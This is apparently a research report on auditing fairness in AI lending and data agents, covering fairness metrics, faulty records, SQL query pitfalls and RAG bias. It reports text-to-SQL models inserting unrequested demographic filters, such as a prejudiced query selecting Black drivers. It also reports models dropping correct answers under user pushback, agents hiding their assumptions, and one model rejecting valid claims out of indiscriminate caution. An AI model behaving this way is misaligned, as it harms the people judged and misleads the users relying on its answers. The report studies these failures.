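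Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to look for wrong labels using the data alone. An analyst trains a model to predict the recorded outcome, then measures how often, within each group, it ranks a recorded repayer above a recorded non-repayer. A model that predicted true repayment perfectly would do this every time in group A. In B, 120 of the 320 recorded non-repayers did repay, and the model could rank them against recorded repayers only by chance, so its success rate would fall to 81%. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, though B's borrowers might just be harder to predict. The gap is easy to overlook because the full measure averages it with another, which pairs repayers from one group with non-repayers from the other, and in this example the two cancel out exactly.

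### Comparing the decisions

Suppose the lender replaces its rule about similar borrowers with an agent that scores people one by one. It back-tests the agent by having it score 1,000 past borrowers as though they were applying again, and an outside investigation has established who actually repaid. In group A, 720 of 900 people repaid. The agent approves 720 people in this group, of whom 648 repaid. In group B, 80 of 100 people repaid. The agent approves 55 people in this group, of whom 50 repaid.

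| Quantity | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved ÷ everyone | 720/900 = 80% | 55/100 = 55% |
| True positive rate | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 648/720 = 90% | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| False positive rate | Approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 72/180 = 40% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Precision | Approved repayers ÷ everyone approved | 648/720 = 90% | 50/55 = 90.9% |

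Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. The demographic parity difference here is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. The impact ratio for the same two rates is 0.55/0.80 = 0.69. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced two measures that use the true outcome in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The agent's true positive rates differ by 27.5 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which differ by 15 points. The agent is stricter with B in both cases, approving a smaller share of its repayers and of its non-repayers.

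Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, and the agent almost satisfies it, with 90% in A and 90.9% in B. Precision describes only the people who get a loan, so an auditor who relied on this measure alone would miss that the agent refused 30 of B's 80 repayers. A lender could reach 100% precision in group B by approving a single very safe applicant.

Some of these gaps are more certain than others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found wider confidence intervals for equal opportunity than for demographic parity on two standard datasets, because equal opportunity is calculated from fewer people. In the back-test, B's approval rate is based on 100 people and has a standard error of 5.0 points, while its false positive rate is based on 20 people and has a standard error of 9.7 points. Chance could plausibly explain the 15-point gap in false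 positive rates, but the 27.5-point gap in true positive rates is about five times its standard error. If an agent's answers vary from run to run, a gap must also exceed that variation.

### Judging decisions against the wrong records

Without an outside investigation, an auditor would take the outcomes from the lender's own database, which records only 68 of group B's 80 repayers as having repaid. How this error changes each fairness measure depends on what the agent decided about the other 12.

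| Group B | Truth | Database, if the agent refused all 12 | Database, if the fault hit approved and refused repayers equally | Database, if the agent approved all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| True positive rate | 62.5% | 73.5% | 62.5% | 55.9% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 15.6% | 39.1% | 53.1% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 90.9% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

An agent that reads the same faulty records as the audit will tend to refuse the 12 borrowers whose repayments are missing, because they look like defaulters. The audit then counts these refusals as correct, so the gap in true positive rates between A and B appears to be 16.5 points when it is really 27.5. The counterfactual flip rate, which measures how many decisions change when only the signal of group membership changes, would not detect the problem either, since the repayments would still be missing.

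The approval rate is the same in every column because it doesn't depend on outcomes. The auditor would therefore still notice the gap from the impact ratio of 0.69, but could not tell from that ratio whether faulty records or a real difference in repayment explained it.

One fact from outside the database would help a great deal, namely the number of lost repayments. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate which true error rates are possible when a known share of positive cases is missing from the records. Applied to the lender, the calculation is:

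true positive rate = (recorded repayers approved + hidden repayers approved) / (all recorded repayers + all hidden repayers)

The database shows the 12 hidden repayers as not having repaid. If the agent refused all 12, the database shows 50 approvals among 68 repayers, a rate of 73.5%. It also shows only five approved people without a repayment, so at most five of the hidden repayers can have been approved. The true approval rate among repayers must therefore lie between 50/80 (62.5%) and 55/80 (68.8%). The auditor could reject the recorded rate without knowing which borrowers the fault had affected.

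Wrong records can also make an even-handed agent look biased. Suppose the agent approved 72 of B's 80 repayers and 8 of its 20 non-repayers, the same rates as for group A. If the fault affected approved and refused repayers at the same rate, the database would show repayments for only about 61 of the 80 people approved. Precision in B would appear to be 76.5% instead of 90%, and the false positive rate 59% instead of 40%. The auditor might conclude that the agent was too lenient with B and should become stricter.

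A similar problem affects classifiers that developers adjust until they look fair. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when one group has more label errors, a classifier that looks fair on the recorded labels has different true-positive or false-positive rates across groups when measured against the correct labels. The problem gets worse as the classifier becomes better at predicting the wrong labels.

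### Why the measures conflict

Accurate records would not remove every difficulty, because the measures themselves can conflict. The reason is an identity that links precision, the error rates and the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that repays. Approved repayers make up p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. Approved non-repayers make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

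precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For group A, this is 4 × 1/9 × 90% = 40%, as in the back-test.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that if two groups have different base rates but the same precision, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a decision-maker that approves nobody who would fail to repay. She studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" in COMPAS is a high-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant.

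In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) gives the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both races. Both findings were correct. In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

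*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for three conditions on scores that express a probability. The first, calibration, requires scores to match actual rates in each group, so that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The second requires truly positive people to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for truly negative people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

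A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of positive people and y the average score of negative people, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and hence p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying the conditions even approximately requires either nearly equal p in the two groups or nearly perfect prediction.

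Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group that repays. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their approval rates match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the decisions are no better than random at telling repayers from non-repayers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches this result by a graphical method.

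#### Conflicts that the records create

The true base rate is 80% in both groups, but the lender's database shows 80% for A and 68% for B. The conflict therefore comes from the records, but an auditor who trusted them could cite these theorems and conclude that some unfairness was inevitable. The even-handed agent, which approves 90% of repayers and 40% of non-repayers in each group, satisfies every measure in the first back-test table. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it, since the original agent faced the same base rates and still refused far more of B's repayers than A's.

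Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) make a more general argument of this kind in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, based on an ideal world in which a protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. In that world, base rates are equal across groups, so the main group measures are compatible. Their simulations and a test on American mortgage data suggest that adjusting data towards this ideal can largely remove the conflicts between these measures for trained models.

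The argument needs a moral assumption as well as a statistical one. Leininger and colleagues say that the ideal is justified if one attributes the whole difference in base rates to historical discrimination and biased data collection. In lending, these two causes call for different treatment. If a channel lost records of B's repayments, correcting the base rate makes the data more accurate. If discrimination in the job market lowered the incomes of B's borrowers and they repaid less often, the corrected rate describes a fairer world and overstates how often they are likely to repay. A lender might still have good reason to use the corrected rate, but someone would have to pay for the extra defaults.

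Equal base rates would not necessarily make an observed gap disappear. COMPAS data record new arrests, not new offences, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Fogliato and colleagues therefore examined what would follow if white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants, but police had failed to catch the additional reoffenders, who made up 12% of white defendants. Under most assumptions about which defendants had escaped arrest, the racial gaps in the measures were larger than the recorded ones. No assumption equalised both error rates at the same cut-off score.

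Fogliato and colleagues found that small gaps in arrest records can change the result of a fairness audit. COMPAS passed a statistical test of calibration, but it would have failed if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being caught. Conversely, a risk score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared poorly calibrated between races, but it could have been well calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both calculations assume that the records for black defendants were correct and that nobody was wrongly arrested, so they show how sensitive the audits are to missing data but don't establish the true error rates.

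### When the data leave people out

A database's entries may be accurate but cover an unrepresentative set of people, as is often the case with police records. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate how unfair a classifier could be in the whole population when its data have this fault. The method gives the lowest and highest unfairness across every "possible repair", meaning every dataset that keeps the existing rows, adds missing ones and fits what the analyst knows about the population. The complete data are one of these repairs, so the true figure must lie within the range. There may be infinitely many repairs, but formulas give the limits directly, without building each one.

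The analyst needs to know which characteristics determined who entered the database. Suppose a different lender has records only of people who visited a branch, and within each group the chance of visiting depended only on whether someone lived in a city or the countryside. Its agent approves 85% of urban and 60% of rural applicants from group A, and 70% and 45% from group B. About 90% of the people on record in each group live in cities, so the database shows approval rates of 82.5% for group A and 67.5% for group B, a gap of 15 points.

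Without any outside information about where the groups live, the worst case is that everyone in A is urban and everyone in B is rural:

upper bound = max over u of Pr(approve | A, u) − min over u of Pr(approve | B, u) = 85% − 45% = 40 points

Here u stands for living in a city or in the countryside. The gap in the population could be anything from 0 to 40 points. Now suppose a census shows that 80% of group A and 50% of group B live in cities. The analyst can weight each approval rate by the true share of people:

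gap = sum over u of [Pr(approve | A, u) × Pr(u | A) − Pr(approve | B, u) × Pr(u | B)]

This gives 80% for A and 57.5% for B, a gap of 22.5 points, which is 1.5 times the gap in the database. If several characteristics had affected who visited a branch and the census covered only some of them, the result would be a narrower range instead of a single figure.

The method's main advantage is that it can use population totals, which are much easier to obtain than an unbiased sample of individuals. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are harder to handle because they depend on true outcomes, which outside sources seldom record. Zhu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes avoid this requirement, for instance when the outcome did not directly affect who entered the data. The guarantees all depend on identifying the selection process correctly. If branch staff had also turned some people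 away because of their accents, the true gap could lie outside the calculated range.

The method would not have revealed the faulty payment channel. A repair can add rows but can't change recorded values, so every possible repair of the original table would still list 120 of B's repayers as non-repayers.

### Which measure suits which decision

Demographic parity is the easiest measure to compute from an operational database because it needs no record of outcomes. Ceccon and colleagues consider it especially relevant where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain and a positive decision is desirable, as in credit and employment. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. A perfect predictor of repayment would also violate demographic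 parity whenever the groups' true repayment rates differed.

A gap in approval rates can also arise without discrimination. In 1973, women who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were less likely than men to get in. Salimi and colleagues explain that women tended to apply to departments that accepted fewer people, and within departments they did slightly better than men. They also construct the opposite case, in which overall rates are equal despite large gaps within departments. A college admits 32% of men and 32% of women, but one of its departments admits 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and the other does the reverse.

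A common response is to compare only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as choice of department. This measure, conditional statistical parity, requires someone to decide which respects are legitimate, and it can hide inherited bias. If the lender's auditor compared only borrowers with the same recorded repayment history, an agent that relied entirely on that history would show no gap, because the auditor would be treating the faulty records as a legitimate reason for refusal.

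Equal opportunity comes closer to what most people would want from a lender, since it concerns the borrowers who would repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that it also puts the burden of poor prediction on the decision-maker. A lender that cannot recognise good borrowers in group B has to improve its predictions or accept more bad loans, instead of rejecting more of B's good borrowers. According to Shahbazi and colleagues, equal opportunity is reasonable when false positives do little harm, and equalized odds when they do a lot. Bad loans do a lot of harm to the lender and often to the borrower, which favours equalized odds here. But both measures require trustworthy data on outcomes, which the lender's database lacks.

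Supporters of calibration and predictive parity want a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Supporters of comparing error rates argue that these rates track harm more directly. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that adds a fixed penalty for a high-risk rating. Among people who will not reoffend, the average racial difference in punishment is then that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. COMPAS had false positive rates of 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, so a ten-month penalty would make sentences for black defendants who did not reoffend about two months longer on average than those for their white counterparts.

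*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against judging fairness by error rates. Suppose a lender knows each person's exact chance of repaying and approves everyone above 75%. If a larger share of repayers fall just below that cutoff in group B than in other groups, B will have a lower true positive rate even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone. The paper calls this problem infra-marginality. Error rates depend on people far from the cutoff as well as those near it, whereas the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether everyone faces the same cutoff.

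This is a strong objection when the estimated chances are accurate, but inherited bias makes them inaccurate. Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from similar past borrowers in the same group, and the fault has erased 15% of B's repayments. To meet the same 75% threshold on estimated chances, an applicant from B needs a true chance of about 88%, because 0.88 × 0.85 is roughly 0.75, while an applicant from A needs only 75%.

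## How can a query distort what the records say?

Every fairness measure starts from a list of people, and in a database a query produces that list. Even when every record is correct, a query can leave out part of a group, count some people several times or compare groups that differ in important ways. The database raises no error, because the query is valid. The first examples below involve ordinary features of SQL that affect human analysts as much as agents. The evidence about language models comes from laboratory tests.

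### Joins

A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, such as a customer number. Suppose the lender's agent wants to consider credit history, and looks it up in a table from a credit bureau, a company that collects information on people's borrowing:

```sql
SELECT AVG(l.repaid)
FROM loans l
JOIN bureau b ON b.customer_id = l.customer_id
```

A plain `JOIN` in SQL is an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. Suppose an agent joins a table of customers to a credit bureau's files, and the bureau has files on 95% of the customers in group A and 60% of those in group B. The result leaves out 5% of group A and 40% of group B.

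| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the loan table | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Borrowers left after the join | 8,550 | 600 | 6.6% |
| Borrowers the join drops | 450 | 400 | 47% |

Group B makes up a tenth of the borrowers but nearly half of those the join drops. If borrowers with and without a file have the same recorded repayment rate within each group, the rates stay at 80% for A and 68% for B. But the overall rate rises from 78.8% to 79.2%, closer to the true 80%, because a smaller share of the remaining borrowers have missing repayments. The join therefore makes the faulty payment channel slightly harder to notice.

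The rate within a group can change too. If 300 of the 400 people dropped from B had a recorded repayment, the rate for the remaining 600 would fall from 68% to 63%.

A `LEFT JOIN` would keep all 10,000 borrowers and leave the bureau's columns empty for those without a file. But either kind of join can count people more than once. Suppose all loans last a year, and A's borrowers pay monthly while B's pay weekly. If the agent joins the loans to a schedule with one row per instalment, the result has 108,000 rows for A and 52,000 for B. B has 10% of the borrowers but 32.5% of the rows, and an average over these rows gives each B borrower more than four times the weight of an A borrower.

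### Empty values and thresholds

SQL marks an empty field as NULL. Comparing NULL with a number gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. The 850 borrowers without a bureau file have a NULL score, so they satisfy neither `score >= 600` nor `score < 600`, even though the two conditions together cover every possible score. Adding either one to the `LEFT JOIN` query as a `WHERE` clause would drop these borrowers again.

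A SQL condition that excludes one value also excludes rows where that field is blank (`NULL`), so `WHERE employer <> 'Acme'` removes Acme's staff and everyone with no recorded employer. `AVG(income)` skips people with no recorded income, without showing how many it skipped. Since blanks are often more common in some groups than others, as in the Adult survey data, both queries can leave out more of one group than another.

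Thresholds can remove a whole group for a sensible reason. Analysts often leave out small categories because their averages are unreliable:

```sql
SELECT postcode, AVG(repaid)
FROM loans
GROUP BY postcode
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 100
```

Suppose group A's borrowers live in 30 postcodes with 300 borrowers each, and group B's live in 20 other postcodes with 50 each. If a query leaves out postcodes with fewer than a minimum number of borrowers, any minimum from 51 to 300 returns all 30 of group A's postcodes and nobody from group B. A minimum of 50 would have kept everyone.

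A filter can also introduce bias when the original data have none, as Salimi and colleagues warn. Suppose the payment channel lost nothing, so 80% of each group correctly shows as having repaid, and the agent reads only loans with a written note on file. Staff write a note about every unpaid loan and whenever a borrower who is repaying visits a branch, which half of A's repayers and a tenth of B's do. Among loans with notes, 3,600 of 5,400 in A were repaid (67%), compared with 80 of 280 in B (29%). The filter creates this entire gap, because having a note depends on both a borrower's group and whether they repaid.

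### Row limits

Many tools return only the first part of a long result, often through a clause such as `LIMIT 100`. SQL doesn't guarantee which 100 rows come back unless the query also specifies an order. For example, `ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 100` returns the lender's 100 largest loans, which might include none from group B.

Zhang describes a hypothetical query that matches 343 accounts but returns only 100. If an agent finds that 12 of the 100 meet some further condition, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because any of the 243 missing accounts might also meet it. Likewise, if an agent saw 100 of the lender's 10,000 borrowers and none were from B, it could be sure only that B had between 0 and 9,900 members. Small samples can miss small groups even when they are chosen at random. Ten randomly chosen files would include nobody from B about 35% of the time.

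Zhang notes that many tools cap their results without indicating what they left out, and that document similarity search systems rarely report what share of the relevant material they found. He proposes that databases attach this information to each result. That would reveal a row limit but not the inner join, because the query was for borrowers with a bureau file and it returned all 9,150 of them.

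### Simpson's paradox

A query can count everyone exactly once and still mislead. The 1973 Berkeley admissions, where women did worse than men overall but not within departments, are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset reverses when the parts are combined. A simplified case with two departments and invented numbers shows how it happens:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
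|---|---|---|
| Less selective department | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| More selective department | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both departments | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

Women do better in both departments, but most of them apply to the one that rejects most people. An agent asked whether admissions treat men and women alike might well write the obvious query, `SELECT gender, AVG(admitted) FROM applications GROUP BY gender`, which returns only the last row. For each gender g, it computes:

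admission rate = sum over departments d of Pr(admitted | g, d) × Pr(d | g)

The second factor, the share of each gender's applicants who chose each department, differs between men and women. Replacing it with Pr(d), the share of all applicants who chose the department, gives both genders the same mix of departments. The rates then become 40% for men and 45% for women.

*Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) compares admission rates for men and women in 4,428 real Berkeley applications. The plain query returned a rate of 46% for men and a much lower rate for women. After a correction that held the mix of departments equal, the rates were 27% for men and 32% for women.

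An agent can also produce a misleading result by breaking its figures down. In their 2019 paper on causal fairness, Salimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical college that admits every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half the women and half the men are qualified. Women apply in equal numbers to two departments, and 80% of those who choose the first are qualified, compared with 20% of those who choose the second. Only a tenth of the men apply to the first department, and all of them are qualified, compared with 44% of the men who apply to the second. Women therefore have a lower admission rate in each department (80% against 100%, and 20% against 44%), although gender plays no part in the decisions. Here the overall figures, 50% for each gender, are less misleading. Which comparison is right depends on why people applied where they did, and the admissions table may not record that.

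### How HypDB checks a query

Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu built HypDB, a system that automatically checks for this problem in queries that compute an average for each of two groups, like the Berkeley query above. HypDB classifies such a query as biased if the groups also differ in other columns that affect the outcome. This is a narrower meaning of "bias" than the one used in the rest of this report.

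To detect bias, HypDB tests whether the group column is statistically independent of those other columns. It measures the link between them by their mutual information, which is zero when knowing the group doesn't help predict the values in the other columns. Chance alone produces a small positive value in any finite table, so HypDB estimates how strong the link would be if the values in the group column were shuffled at random. If shuffling rarely produces a link as strong as the real one, HypDB reports the query as biased.

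The researchers' main example compares two airlines at four airports. United had fewer delays at each airport, but American had fewer overall because it flew more often from airports where delays were rare. The mutual information between airline and airport was 0.25, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

HypDB then explains the bias by ranking the columns. Let T be the group column, V the set of other relevant columns and I the mutual information. The responsibility of a column Z is:

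responsibility(Z) = [I(T; V) − I(T; V | Z)] / (the sum of the same difference over every column in V)

The numerator measures how much of the link disappears once Z is held fixed. HypDB also lists the combinations of values that contribute most. For Berkeley, these include men admitted by departments A and B and women rejected by department F.

Finally, HypDB rewrites the query. It divides the table into blocks of people who match on the relevant columns, averages the outcome for each group within each block, and combines the blocks with the same weights for both groups. For the two-department example, the rewritten query would look roughly like this:

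```sql
WITH blocks AS (
  SELECT gender, department, AVG(admitted) AS rate
  FROM applications
  GROUP BY gender, department),
weights AS (
  SELECT department, COUNT(*) / 2000.0 AS w
  FROM applications
  GROUP BY department
  HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gender) = 2)
SELECT gender, SUM(rate * w)
FROM blocks JOIN weights USING (department)
GROUP BY gender
```

This query returns 40% for men and 45% for women.

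Misleading comparisons were common in the airline data. The researchers generated 1,000 random queries comparing two airlines and had HypDB rewrite each one. More than 10% of the queries that had shown a significant difference no longer did after the rewrite. In 20% of cases, the rewritten query favoured the other airline. These were random queries on one dataset, so they don't show how often an analyst or agent would be misled in practice.

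#### Income in the Adult data

In the Adult data, 11% of women and 30% of men have an income above $50,000. Several earlier studies treated this gap as evidence of discrimination. HypDB found the comparison biased, with marital status responsible for 58% of the difference and education for 13%. When it estimated the direct effect of gender, leaving out effects that pass through columns such as marital status, education and occupation, the figures were 10% for women and 11% for men.

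If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, comparing people within the same occupation would hide that discrimination, so the small remaining gap doesn't show that women faced little of it. A second case in the same study shows that people can be harmed without a direct effect. The retailer Staples set its online prices partly by how far a customer lived from competitors' stores. Income had no direct effect on price, but people with low incomes tended to live further away and so paid more.

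HypDB's explanation for the Adult data was more useful than its corrected figures. It showed that the data contain more married men than married women, and that marriage is associated with high income. From this, the researchers concluded that the income column could record household income as reported for tax, in which case a married person's figure might include a spouse's earnings. They advise against using the dataset to investigate gender discrimination.

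#### What HypDB assumes

HypDB's answers describe cause and effect only if several assumptions hold. The table must be a random sample of the population, which operational databases seldom are, and it must include all the columns that matter. The Berkeley data lack applicants' qualifications, so the researchers don't treat even the corrected figures as causal. HypDB also assumes that columns which look statistically independent have no causal link, but two opposite effects can cancel out and make linked columns look independent.

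The method also works only on a single table, and the 2019 paper lists databases with several linked tables as future work. In the rewritten query, the `HAVING` line discards any block that contains only one group. Suppose only some of B's borrowers used the faulty payment channel, and HypDB treated the channel as a relevant column. No one from A used it, so the rewritten query would drop every borrower whose repayments might have gone missing, and B's rate would look normal.

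### Conditions that nobody asked for

A language model can also distort a query by adding a condition the user didn't request. Suppose a manager asks how many dependable borrowers the lender has, and the model adds `AND customer_group = 'A'`. The count would leave out group B even if every record were accurate. This bias comes from the model's training, so it isn't inherited from the database, but it reaches the decision as inherited bias does, as a number from the database.

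*Uncovering and Categorizing Social Biases in Text-to-SQL* (2023) introduced a test set, BiaSpider, to measure this behaviour. The researchers started from Spider, a standard collection of databases and questions for testing text-to-SQL. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to identify the 607 of Spider's 1,020 tables that describe people. They added columns for ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, age and politics to each of these tables, and two of the three versions of the test set also have columns for specific groups. They then had GPT-3 reword the questions to include a judgemental word, which could be negative ("lazy"), positive ("confident") or comparative ("worse"). Nothing in the databases connected these words with any group.

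A model should ignore the word or point out that the database has no information about it. The bias score measures how often it does something else:

bias score = 100 × (queries that use a demographic column the question did not call for) / (all queries)

If the original question asked about age, for example, a query that used the age column did not count as biased.

| Text-to-SQL model | Language model it was built on | Accuracy on the original Spider questions | Bias score |
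|---|---|---|---|
| RATSQL | BERT | 65.6% | 40.0 to 55.8 |
| UNISAR | BART | 70.0% | 11.6 to 12.9 |
| PICARD | T5 | 71.9% | 9.2 to 10.0 |

The ranges cover the three versions of the test and four sets of words. GPT-3, which was given worked examples but no special training for the task, scored between 8.0 and 10.6 on the version with the most added columns. Accuracy was a poor guide to bias. RATSQL was only about six points less accurate than PICARD, but its bias score was at least four times as high.

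Some of the queries were plainly prejudiced. When asked for the names of "dumb" school bus drivers, PICARD added a condition that selected rows where ethnicity was "Black". The Spider training data contain almost no demographic terms or insults, so the researchers conclude that the models learned these associations from their earlier training on general text.

However, the scores probably overstate prejudice. They count any unrequested demographic column, even in queries that make no sense. In one query, RATSQL compared people's religion with a list of identification numbers, which looks more like an error than a stereotype. Positive words also produced scores about as high as negative ones. The study doesn't report how often the models used the added columns when the question was neutral, so readers can't tell how much of the effect came from the judgemental words and how much from the extra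 columns in the table.

All four language models date from 2020 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. AgentFairBench is more recent, but its models did not write queries. The BiaSpider method would be easy to repeat because the unwanted condition appears in the query text. An inner join that drops 40% of a group is harder to spot because its text doesn't mention any group.

### Do agents notice?

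Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise these statistical traps when someone describes them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested five models on 454 short written cases, with traps that included Simpson's paradox. In the part about mistaking correlation for causation, the models rejected 96% to 100% of the false claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of the valid claims, so some of this was indiscriminate caution.

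In another part of the test, the models were less reliable when a user told them that their answer was probably wrong and asked them to think again. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers, GPT-4-Turbo 37.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.2%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are out of date. The test cases also gave the models the relevant facts, whereas an agent looking at a single average from a database would first have to suspect that something was missing.

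Zhang cites less encouraging evidence about this first step. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that text-to-SQL agents made assumptions without disclosing them and often failed to ask the user questions they had already identified as worth asking. In other work he cites, language models reasoned less well over defective tables and rarely reported the defects.

Developers have built some relevant checks into agents. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that counts the missing values in each column before it starts. One of its three methods of writing code begins by listing likely mistakes, including double counting, incorrect joins and mishandled empty values. These checks could prevent some of the errors above, but a count by column doesn't show whose values are missing. After a `LEFT JOIN` to the bureau table, it would report that 8.5% of borrowers had no credit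 score, but not that the figure was 5% for A and 40% for B.

Error handling is unlikely to help either, because a query that drops part of a group runs normally. Rahman and colleagues found that most data science agents ran code in controlled settings with little ability to recover from errors, but even an agent with excellent error recovery would have no error to respond to in this case.

None of these studies removed part of a group from a query's result and measured whether an agent noticed. If the agent had access to a column recording who belongs to B, it could easily check by counting borrowers by group before and after the join. The count for B would fall from 1,000 to 600.

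## How closely do language models follow the records they retrieve?

A language model turns the records a query returns into an answer. A model that followed the records exactly would carry all of their skew into the decision, while one that ignored them would rely only on what it had learned in training. In experiments, most models fall between these extremes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tests of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than from real decisions.

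*Fair RAG*, by Haque, Fu and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a RAG system can become biased. The retriever, the program that selects documents, may return a skewed set, and the model may carry that skew into its decision. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), provides the most detailed measurements of the second.

### Controlling what the model reads

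The experiment tested four small open models from 2024 on questions with two acceptable answers. One gender question asked for a philosopher whose work had impact and offered Plato and Susanne Langer. One political question asked about the effects of animal agriculture and offered a liberal and a conservative opinion. The 220 gender questions used four wordings for each of 55 occupations, and there were 200 political questions. Because neither answer is wrong, a model with no preference should choose each gender or political side about equally often overall.

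The researchers measured any preference with a simple score:

bias score = (answers favouring group 1 − answers favouring group 2) / (all questions)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A negative score means the model favoured men or liberal opinions, and a positive score means it favoured women or conservative opinions. If a model answers every question and scores −0.5, it has chosen the man 75% of the time. The same formula applies to collections of documents, so a collection in which 75% of the biographies are of men also scores −0.5.

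A retriever normally picks the documents most similar to the question, which leaves the researcher no control over how many concern each group. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the collection by group and searched each part separately. For each position p in the list of documents, their system took a document from group 1 with probability m_p and from group 2 otherwise. The expected score of the documents in that position is:

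E_p = 2 × m_p − 1

If m_1 is 0.8, for example, the first document is about a woman for 80% of questions, and E_1 is 0.6.

They then had each model answer the questions under every mix in a grid. With two documents, each position took one of six values, giving 36 combinations. Three documents with four values gave 64, and five documents with two values gave 32. The random selection is the main strength of this design. The questions and the model stayed the same across mixes, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the documents.

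### A linear relation

The results lay close to a straight line. Zhao and colleagues describe the score of a model's answers, R, as a weighted sum of the scores at each position, plus a constant:

R = w_1 × E_1 + w_2 × E_2 + … + w_k × E_k + b

The weight w_p measures how strongly the answers respond to the document in position p. A weight of 1 would mean that a change in those documents carried over fully to the answers, and a weight of 0 would mean that it had no effect. The constant b covers the model's own preference and anything else the documents' groups don't explain.

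Because each position has its own weight, the order of the documents can matter as much as the mix. Suppose a model has weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three documents and a constant of −0.1 (these numbers are invented). In one position, 80% of the documents are about women, and in the other two, 20% are. If the position with mostly women comes first, the predicted score is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.6) − 0.1 = 0.02

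The model would choose women and men almost equally often. If that position comes last, the prediction falls to −0.46, and the model would choose the woman 27% of the time. The overall share of documents about women is 40% in both cases.

The fitted weights for document positions differed between models and topics. On political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to documents near the start of the list, Mistral to those near the start and the end, and Qwen about equally to all of them. On gender questions, Llama still responded most to early documents, but Qwen responded more to later ones. Adding documents reduced the weight of each position. In some tests with five documents on gender questions, a few weights were negative, so putting more women in the documents at those positions made the model choose women slightly less often. The researchers suggest that redundant or conflicting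 material may be the cause.

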